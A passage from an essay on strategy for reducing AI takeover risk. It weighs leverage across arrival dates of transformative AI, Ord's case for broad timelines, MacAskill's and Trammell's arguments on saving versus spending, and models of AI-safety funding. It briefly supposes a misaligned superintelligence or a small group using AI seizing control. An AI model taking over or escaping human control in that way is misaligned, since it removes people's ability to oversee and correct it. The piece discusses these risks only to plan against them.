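| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Resulting estimate of V | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning about the first row shows why a later date has drawbacks as well as benefits. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival and a 22% risk that a small group then seizes power there, which contributes about 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China a 10% chance of the same advantage and puts the risk of extreme concentration there at 50%, which adds 5 points. By 2035 the American contribution falls to 5.5 points because institutions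 have had more time to prepare, but the Chinese contribution rises to 15, which cancels most of the benefit of waiting.

V is highest in the 2035 scenario on both sets of figures. It is about 1.29 times its value in the 2027 scenario on one set (0.27 against 0.21) and about 1.54 times on MacAskill's (0.068 against 0.044). If a person working against takeover could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 one only if she could lower it there by more than about 1.3 points, or 1.5 points on MacAskill's figures.

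This break-even figure leaves out how likely each scenario is. If she thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027, a plan that works only in the 2027 scenario has to reduce risk about four to four and a half times as much as a rival plan would in 2035. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely can use the original 29% to 54%.

According to Forethought, a 2045 plan would need to reduce takeover risk by 58% to 93% more than a 2035 plan. The 93% looks like an arithmetic error, since Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would lower the 93% to about 75%, but wouldn't change her ranking of the three dates.

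A bigger problem is that much of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from guesses about whether people with good values will hold power and whether they will reason and bargain well. The first two rows of the table alone give an advantage of only 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill, and these guesses account for nearly all the rest. Taylor calls her numbers for both questions "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the last row.

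The two authors don't place much weight on the ranking either. They had expected V to be higher if AI came later, because an early transition seemed so chaotic, and they changed their minds partly because of China's growing chance of leading. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rate the earliest scenario highest. They think considering V at all matters more than their estimates of it. This seems right, since the estimates are too rough to justify rejecting a project for 2027 that falls just short of a 29% threshold.

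Taylor's V for 2027 is almost five times MacAskill's, a much larger gap than any between dates. The gap barely affects which date someone working against takeover should choose, because that choice depends only on the ratio of V between dates. But it makes preventing a takeover almost five times as valuable on Taylor's figures, so it could easily change whether a person should work on preventing one at all.

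### Researchers, funders and people working on the quality of the future

Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately are most likely to pass the 2027 test. If AI arrives soon, MacAskill and Taylor expect skilled people to be scarcer than money, because there is no time to train more. If a researcher could remove 2 units of takeover risk in the 2027 scenario but only 1 in the 2035 scenario, when the field is more crowded, then on Taylor's figures the researcher's work is worth 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 in the first and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27 in the second.

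A funder may have more leverage if AI comes later, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. New organisations need staff and managers before they can use the money. Suppose a fund could remove 1 unit of risk by 2027 but 2 units by 2035. The results are then 0.21 for 2027 and 0.54 for 2035, so the funder has much more leverage with the later date.

Forethought gives another reason for funders to favour a slower transition. Once an AI can do a particular research job, a funder can hire as many equally skilled copies as she can afford. She benefits most from a long period in which such systems match human researchers and remain under human control. This advantage is probably smaller than it was in January 2026, because AI now leads part of the research at Anthropic and money can probably buy some of this labour already.

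P matters to people who want to improve the quality of the future. MacAskill and Taylor think takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, since more people will have worked on preventing it and progress after automation will probably be slower. One reason for doubt, they say, is that today's systems gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not. They still expect the overall risk to fall with time.

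If P is 0.6 in the 2027 scenario and 0.8 in the 2045 one, the same improvement in V is worth a third more in 2045. MacAskill and Taylor therefore tentatively recommend that people working to improve V focus on long timelines. A high risk of takeover may increase the leverage of someone trying to prevent one, but it reduces the leverage of someone designing better institutions for afterwards, since those institutions are less likely to be used.

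The recommendation is fragile because nobody knows how ΔV changes with the date. Researchers have analysed some threats, including AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the last few years, so they may find much better ideas by 2045. But many people in AI safety now work for the leading companies or know people who do. They would lose much of this access if a government took over AI development or Chinese companies moved ahead. With the figures above, a person who could improve V twice as much in 2027 as in 2045 would have more leverage in 2027, despite the higher risk of takeover.

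Greenblatt considered this the most appealing objection to his view. It assumes that a large share of people should work on the quality of the future, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives later. He accepted neither claim but was very uncertain about both.

A person's influence also depends on their age and position. Delaney suggests that people in leading AI companies or important government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. A student has almost no leverage over a transition in 2027, but could be running a government department by 2045. For the field as a whole, Delaney tentatively favours planning for the 30th percentile of the forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived.

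The date at which a person has most leverage is not necessarily the one she should want. Suppose P is 0.6 in 2027 and 0.7 in 2035. With Taylor's values for V, the future is worth about 0.13 in the 2027 scenario and 0.19 in the 2035 scenario. The researcher should prefer 2035 for the world's sake, although her own work would count for more in 2027. If she could help delay AI, the improvement from 0.13 to 0.19 would be a benefit of the delay itself, which comparisons that take the date as given leave out.

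### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord begins his case for broad timelines by noting that many experts have studied the same evidence and reached very different conclusions. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to be confident that nearly all the others are wrong. Even individual forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is known for believing in short timelines, gave an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at almost every mental task.

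Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in 65% of cases. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026) gives Ord's median as 2038 and his 80% range as roughly three years to more than a hundred. Ord is forecasting AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. This is a higher standard than automating AI research, so part of his apparent disagreement with Greenblatt comes from forecasting different things.

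When AI arrives also affects which plans make sense, because the world will change in the meantime. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a large language model or published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading systems. By 2035, different companies might lead, Chinese chipmakers might have caught up, and mass unemployment might have made voters much keener on regulation. He told Wiblin that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if the transition were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away.

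Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is a problem for slow projects, but Ord thinks people exaggerate it. A book takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, which reduces the book's expected value by 20%. A quick project that is certain to be in time is better only if a book that was also in time would do less than 1.25 times as much good.

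The discount becomes larger once we include leverage. Suppose the quick project would do 3 units of good if AI arrives within five years, because so few people are working on the problem, and 1 unit if it arrives later. Its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4 units. The book does no good if AI arrives early, so to match this it must do at least 1.75 units of good if AI arrives later. Ord accepts that neglect can matter more than the chance of finishing too late, but he also thinks a person's best option is often several times better than her next best, in which case the book could still be the right choice.

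His examples of slow projects that succeeded include Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate more effectively and which now has more than 10,000 members. He also mentions AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found when they met ten years earlier and that now employs hundreds of people. These cases show that slow projects can have effects far beyond their founders' labour. But they are poor evidence of the average return because they leave out failures, such as organisations that closed after three years and books that hardly anyone read.

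Ord agrees that people should hedge against AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared, and he thinks governments do far too little of this. He worries that specialists in AI risk may have the opposite problem and be staking too much on early arrival. By analogy, a mayor who is told that a volcano might erupt within a year or not for ten should prepare an evacuation plan at once and also start building defences against the lava. No single person has to do both kinds of work, and Ord would rather people specialise in the arrival dates that suit their abilities, as long as somebody is working on each plausible date.

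A group that divides its work this way can respond to new evidence by moving people between projects. The same evidence may raise or lower an individual's estimate of her own leverage. Suppose a forecast moves 10 percentage points of probability from the 2035 scenario to the 2027 one. On the figures above, the expected value of the researcher's work rises by 0.1 × (0.42 − 0.27), or 0.015, while the funder's falls by 0.1 × (0.54 − 0.21), or 0.033. A person who would reduce takeover risk by exactly 29% more in 2027 than in 2035 has the same leverage as before.

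Recent forecasts leave people much to work out for themselves. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in August, reports that their timelines had shortened slightly. One of the forecasters gives a 60% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down, so they deliberately leave out one of the main ways people might influence the outcome. A first-year doctoral student who finds the forecast convincing should probably expect her thesis to have less influence, while her supervisor, who can begin testing today's models next week, may have reason to expect her own work to have more.

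## Whether influence is greatest before, during or after the transition

Suppose we knew that AI would automate AI research in 2031 and that the transition would be over by 2036. Someone with ten years of work or a million dollars to give would still have to decide when to give it. She could act before 2031, while few people are involved, wait until the systems that matter exist and the decisions that matter are being made, or save some of her time or money for after the transition.

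### Work that belongs early and work that belongs late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord argued that the best time to do such work depends on what kind of work it is. People see distant dangers poorly, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that AI was not the most serious danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have done the same work. If she had waited, she would have known better what to work on. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

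Other work is more valuable early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course as soon as possible. A degree or a better-run organisation makes work more productive in every later year. Recruits bring in more recruits, and Ord guessed that one early hour of movement building could yield a hundred hours of labour later. Some research also has to be done in stages, each building on the one before. He was least certain about this reason, since the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

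He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth and choosing a direction, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a recent survey in which experts typically gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the most eminent of them typically gave the same chance by 2050.

If the transition starts in 2031, the second stage of his plan should already have begun. Suppose an hour of recruiting brings in labour that grows by 30% a year. An hour spent recruiting in 2014 would yield about 87 hours of labour by 2031, but an hour spent in 2027 would yield fewer than three. As the transition approaches, recruiting loses most of its advantage over direct work, and direct work becomes more valuable because people can see more clearly what is needed.

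Ord considered money, recruits and political influence fairly safe to build up early, since people can redirect them once they understand the danger better. The founding of OpenAI is a reason to doubt this, because worry about AI helped bring its founders into the field, and the writers who had raised the alarm could not then redirect the founders. Ord did warn that fast growth might change a movement's values.

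### Acting during the transition or after it

People who act during the transition can see which companies lead and how their systems work, and they can use those systems. In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, discussed with Wiblin a plan for "crunch time", when AI is automating AI research. Under the plan, developers would use some of that AI labour to make the next systems safe. A safety researcher might then direct more work in a month than she had done in her whole career. But developers in a race would want the same labour to make their systems more capable, and the pressure on them would probably be strongest then.

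Even if influence is enormous in this period, most people may have none of it. In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell made a similar point about the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis was pivotal, but he doubted that money could have done much to change how it went, because presidents and other world leaders had the influence and nobody could buy it from them.

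Machine learning researchers may have the most influence before the transition. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to do it soon, because threatening to stop work gives them little leverage once AI can do the work. A head of state may have more influence later, because her power to command and negotiate matters most when there is something dangerous to stop.

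Developers could also lengthen the period in which effort is most useful. Bostrom (2026) concludes that, on many assumptions, the best strategy is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He is asking when to deploy AI rather than when people have the most leverage, but if developers followed his advice, safety researchers would have some time to work with a finished system before it was fully deployed. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

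Influence may be greatest after the transition, because people often make the rules for a new order some time after it begins. Britain recognised American independence in 1783, but delegates did not write the constitution until 1787. Trammell's examples include the early church councils, which affected billions of people by deciding questions such as whether Christians had to be circumcised. He also imagines a constitutional convention after a third world war, where changing one letter could affect a world government for as long as it lasted.

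People might face comparable decisions after the transition, about who may settle other star systems, what rights digital minds should have, or how to divide power between states. An altruist who took part in these negotiations could have enormous influence even if she had no role in developing AI. But if one group gained complete control during the transition, it would have no reason to negotiate.

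### MacAskill's inductive argument

MacAskill has a more general reason to expect later people to have more influence. His inductive argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The influence of comparable people has increased over time, mainly because they have had more knowledge and better opportunities.
- Knowledge and opportunities will continue to improve.
- So we should expect the people to whom we can pass our resources to have more influence than we do.

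The first premise is easiest to accept for 1600, when educated people still believed in witches. MacAskill thinks it also holds for 1920 and 1970. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. As a check, MacAskill asks how well people at each date could help their own contemporaries. In the 1920s nobody could buy cheap lifesaving medicine for the world's poorest people, because it did not exist.

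Trammell warned in his interview that we use hindsight to pick out the people in the past who worked on the right things. Some donors today are probably making choices that will look just as good in fifty years, but we don't know which ones. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, countered that a thoughtful philanthropist in the 1950s or 1960s might well have worked on preventing nuclear war or eradicating smallpox, which still look like excellent choices. Trammell agreed that there were arguments on both sides. His warning is a fair defence of the premise for typical donors, though someone with unusually good judgement could still have done better in 1960 than most people do now.

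The second premise relies on better education, better tools and further moral progress. MacAskill points out that Parfit himself thought secular ethics was at a very early stage. If people may soon discover that we are badly wrong about what matters, they will probably spend money better than we can. Parfit's hope for moral progress therefore makes it harder to believe that the present is the most influential time.

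Mogensen finds the evidence for an upward trend in influence thin. MacAskill compares the present with several earlier dates but says little about how those dates compare with each other. If influence was flat from 1600 to 1970 and then jumped, his comparisons would all give the same results, but there would be no long upward trend to extend into the future.

Mogensen's more important objection is that the level of influence doesn't determine whether people should save. A donor needs to compare what she can achieve by spending with what she can achieve by investing at the same date. Suppose spending a unit of resources directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, while investing it at those dates was worth 3, 12 and 60. Influence has risen a hundredfold, yet people should have invested in 1600 and 1900 and should spend today. Mogensen considers a case in which the two values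 rise together and are always equal, so that the upward trend gives no reason to prefer either.

His case is possible but hard to satisfy, because the value of investing depends partly on what later people can do with the money. If direct spending achieved 1 unit in 1600 and 10 in 1900, money saved in 1600 that kept its value until 1900 would have achieved 10. For investing to achieve only 1, savers would have had to expect to lose nine-tenths of their money to war, theft or trustees with other aims. Expected losses may have been about that large for much of history. Trammell remarks that a fund in ancient Greece might have lasted only until the Persians pillaged it.

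MacAskill's argument therefore supports saving only if enough of the money will reach people who use it well. This has become more plausible over the centuries in peaceful countries with secure property, but a transition to advanced AI could make it much less plausible within a few years.

### Whether the trend would survive

Everything in MacAskill's historical comparison happened while humans were the most capable agents on Earth. As people learned more, they could generally act on what they learned. After the transition, knowledge might grow faster than ever while humans lose the opportunity to use it.

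Better knowledge after the transition helps only if there is still a decision to make. Suppose a donor has a 55% chance of choosing rightly now, and her successor would have a 95% chance with the knowledge available after the transition. If a right choice does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the donor should act now if her successor has less than a one-in-nine chance of being able to act.

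MacAskill mentions in a footnote that each year brings some risk of extinction or lock-in, so an earlier century is more likely to come before either. He includes that risk in the rate at which a donor should discount the future, not in his definition of how influential a time is. A donor could therefore accept that people in 2100 will have more influence if they are free to act, and still spend everything today because extinction or lock-in may come first.

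The successor does not have to be human. MacAskill suggests that donors think of future people, somewhat cold-heartedly, as "machines for converting resources into good outcomes". An AI that shared a donor's values and managed her money competently would be an excellent successor in this sense. The inductive argument might become stronger if humans handed control of events to such AIs, but the donor would have no successor if a misaligned AI or a dictator took control. We can't tell from the historical trend which of these will happen.

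### Leaving the problems to later AI

If an AI might be a better successor than any human, perhaps people should leave most of their problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument for doing so. On this argument, a superintelligence that doesn't share human aims will take over, making any earlier work on space law or digital minds irrelevant. One that does share them can solve those problems far better than people can today. Alignment would therefore be the only problem worth working on beforehand.

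They agree that waiting is right for some work. Someone who expects AI to transform drug discovery soon has less reason to spend years searching for drugs by hand, since her work would help only until the AI arrived. They think preparation for nanotechnology can mostly wait too, though a few people should develop expertise in it.

But some dangers will come before an AI that can deal with them. A group might use moderately capable systems to seize a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to happen earlier than an AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to take power alone. The group would then own the more capable AI that came later, so nobody could use it to remove them.

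In other cases, the chance to prevent a danger comes long before the danger itself. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these may affect how many drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They would like a new treaty to require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Few people care about such missions yet, so governments might accept the clause without much argument.

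A precedent could also have very little effect. The existing space treaty has lasted for decades, but hardly anyone could have profited by breaking it in that time. If AI made asteroids and distant stars worth fighting over, the strongest country might ignore a clause it had accepted when the clause had no practical effect.

The argument from delays is stronger. If AI automates research in 2031, the American president at the time will probably be the winner of the 2028 election, and even a superintelligent adviser could not change that result afterwards. Officials also need years to learn enough to judge advice, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that officials could catch up once events were moving quickly.

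Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. For example, the United States and China could each promise to share power and benefits if it built superintelligence first. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of an enormous prize to a 20% chance of all of it. If a share's value is the square root of its size, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once one side has won, it can keep everything and has no selfish reason to agree.

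If a leader's satisfaction increased in exact proportion to the resources she controlled, she would be indifferent between the guarantee and the gamble, so the deal would not attract her even beforehand. The loser would also need some way to hold the winner to its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such commitments would be hard to make credible, and hope that AI could help.

People can also change how soon AI helps with a problem and whom it helps. They can collect data that a specialised system needs, or remove rules that stop civil servants from using the best models. When research is moving very fast, getting AI's help a few months earlier could provide a huge amount of useful labour at a crucial time. Developers can decide in advance whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician or question her plans.

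These replies refute the claim that everything except alignment can wait, but they don't show that people have more influence before the transition than during it, because MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how much any of the early work would achieve. Even if countries could agree to a treaty clause only in 2027, it might do less good than a month of well-directed AI research in 2032.

### Weighting decisions by leverage

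In *Timelines to what?*, published on Coefficient Giving's Substack in June 2026, tlevin argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. The post includes a rough numerical comparison of periods. In conversation with tlevin, Ryan Greenblatt endorsed roughly the shares in the second column below. The weights are tlevin's guesses about how much influence a person would have over decisions in each period.

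| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight | Share × weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 103.3. tlevin calls the result decision importance, adjusted for leverage.

Greenblatt thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031, yet he expects 40% of the important decisions to come after 2036. If people survive the most dangerous period, they will still have to decide how to use what AI has made possible. In the unweighted figures, the largest share of important decisions therefore falls after the transition has probably begun, and perhaps after it has ended. With the weights applied, the largest share falls before 2029.

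This result depends almost entirely on the weights. If we reverse them, so that people have three times as much influence after 2036 and a third as much before 2029, the shares become 3%, 15%, 12% and 71%. More generally, if the first weight is w and the last is 1/w, the period before 2029 has the largest share only when w is more than about 1.7. tlevin thought the arguments for a ratio higher than three were about as good as those for a lower one.

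The periods also differ in length. When tlevin wrote, 2029 was about two and a half years away, so a 15% share came to 6% a year. The next period has about 6% a year and the one after it 5%. The period after 2036 has a 40% share but no end date. If its decisions take ten years, they average 4% a year, and if they take a century, 0.4%. Even without any weights, these figures do not show that an average year after the transition is more important than a year before it.

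Using the weighted figures to choose a time to act has a deeper problem. Greenblatt's arguments for the high early weight compare worlds in which AI arrives early with worlds in which it arrives late. If we fix the arrival in 2031, some of them favour acting later. Fewer people will be working on the problem in 2027 than in 2031, which still favours acting early. But he also argued that people work better on dangers that are close and concrete, which now favours waiting. A person's weight for 2027 could then easily be below 1.

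A year's decisions also depend on work from earlier years. A policy researcher might spend 2027 drafting rules that a legislature adopts in 2034. Assigning her work to the period before 2029 because she did it then would mean counting the wrong decisions. So the table is most useful to someone like tlevin's prospective student, who wants to know which decisions she would miss while away.

### Comparing only the times a donor can reach

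In Trammell's model of when to spend, good opportunities are only one reason to pick a particular time. If opportunities never changed, a donor who cared equally about all times would compare how fast her money grows with how fast the cost of doing good rises. Trammell expects the money to grow faster, because most people are impatient.

In an example he gave Wiblin and colleagues, the interest rate is 6% and the cost of improving someone's life rises by 4% a year. Borrowers accept the higher rate because they value next year's wellbeing about 2% less than this year's. A patient donor can therefore do slightly more good with each year she waits, and about 6.7 times as much after a century.

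Danger alone doesn't overturn this reasoning. Trammell argues that if everyone knew of a 1% annual risk of extinction, lenders would demand about 1% more interest, which would compensate a donor for the risk of waiting. She has a reason to hurry only if her opportunities are unusually good now, or if she knows about a danger that lenders have overlooked.

Some philanthropists have tried to delay spending for centuries. Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest for two hundred years. Trammell recalls that one city spent its share after about a hundred years and the other bought bonds that earned little. A man named Holdeen tried to make his descendants rich in a thousand years. His children sued, arguing among other things that the trust would take over the world, and they got the money.

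Because savings can fail in these ways, Trammell thinks a donor who wants to spend now may only need to believe that her century is the most important of the next ten, rather than the most important ever. If she cannot get resources to people living a million years from now, their influence doesn't affect her decision.

MacAskill credits this point to a comment by Greg Lewis and accepts much of it. He restates the hinge hypothesis as a claim about the next thousand years. This version is far more plausible than the original because it compares us with billions of people rather than trillions of trillions. But he still thinks it is unlikely, because fast growth and life on a single planet will probably last for several centuries. He adds that even a very small chance of passing money on for longer than a thousand years could matter, because the sum might become enormous.

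For someone who expects the transition soon, the relevant period may be closer to ten years than a thousand. Let G be the factor by which her savings would grow, S the chance that they survive and remain useful, and L her leverage at each time. She should spend now if:

L<sub>now</sub> > G × S × L<sub>later</sub>

If her savings earn 5% a year for ten years, G is 1.63. With a 2% annual chance of losing them, S is 0.82, so spending now is better only if her leverage today is more than 1.33 times what it will be in ten years. If there is also a 50% chance that the transition makes her savings useless, the threshold falls to 0.67 times. She should then spend today even if a successor whose savings kept their value would have 1.4 times her current leverage. People can therefore be right to act immediately without living at the time of highest leverage in history, or even in their own decade.

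### Whether savings would keep their use

The answer depends heavily on S, and models of AI safety spending have treated it very differently. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder whose only goal is to raise the chance that AGI goes well. She spends on research and on influence over developers, and earns a return on whatever she saves. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so an extra dollar helps most when the outcome is in doubt.

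They concluded that funders should collectively spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and sometimes up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. The best rate for the rest of the decade was about 35% a year if the median arrival date was 2030 and the safety problem was very hard. It was closer to 5% if the median was 2050 and the problem was equally hard, because the funder could save until she had enough money to make a difference.

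Two of their results make the choice of date look less important than Ord's tenfold estimates suggest. In most cases the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's returns. Last-minute spending could also do a great deal. A funder who learned from a "fire alarm" that AGI was about to arrive, and spent 10% of her money over the next six months, did 36% better than she would have with no alarm. Surprisingly, she should also spend more beforehand if such an alarm was possible.

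Their paper, published in October 2022, named the FTX Foundation as one of the field's crucial funders. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation collapsed the next month, and donors who had planned to spend that money slowly could no longer spend it.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, money has no value after AGI arrives, because the funder has by then achieved their goal or failed. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model in which money keeps its value if the AI is friendly. In that model, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to come soon. The two models differ in other ways too, but a funder who expects money to lose its value when AGI arrives will want to spend more before then.

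In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about early-stage research, MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect her investments to grow 10 to 100 times, because markets do not seem to have priced it in.

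The rate at which returns diminish, which is also part of Trammell's model, can reverse this advice. Suppose a donor's savings grow 20-fold and have a 50% chance of remaining useful. That looks like a tenfold gain. But other donors who hold AI shares will be richer too. If total funding also grows 20-fold and the opportunities stay the same, the result depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value:

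- if its value falls with the square root of total funding, saving is worth 20 × 0.5 ÷ √20, or about 2.2 times as much as spending now
- if its value falls in direct proportion to total funding, saving is worth 20 × 0.5 ÷ 20, or half as much

She would then need to know whether the transition creates new things to buy as fast as donors' wealth grows. AI labour might be one of them, but if companies kept their best systems for themselves, or computing power became extremely scarce, she might find nothing useful to spend her fortune on.

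Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that good uses of money take calendar time, so donors should give more now. By its account, MacAskill would still fund today's best opportunities, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it argues that this is far too cautious. Its most obvious example is politics. People would spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections and probably much more in 2028, and a donor who waits until 2031 cannot influence either. A commenter on a forum copy of the reply quotes a stronger view, that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible.

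The main argument of the LessWrong post *We need unhobbled donors* is also about calendar time. Organisations ideally need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, and money that arrives late cannot easily buy a track record. New donors may also not be ready to give before crunch time, so the post concludes that existing donors lose much less by giving too early than by giving too late.

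This argument is persuasive about organisations and elections, but much less so about computing power, which a funder can buy quickly if someone is willing to sell it. It also suggests that early and late spending can complement each other. A funder who wants to spend $100 million on AI safety research in 2031 would need people who can tell good proposals from bad ones and whom the companies trust with access to their models. She would have to start hiring them several years earlier, while most of the money was still invested.
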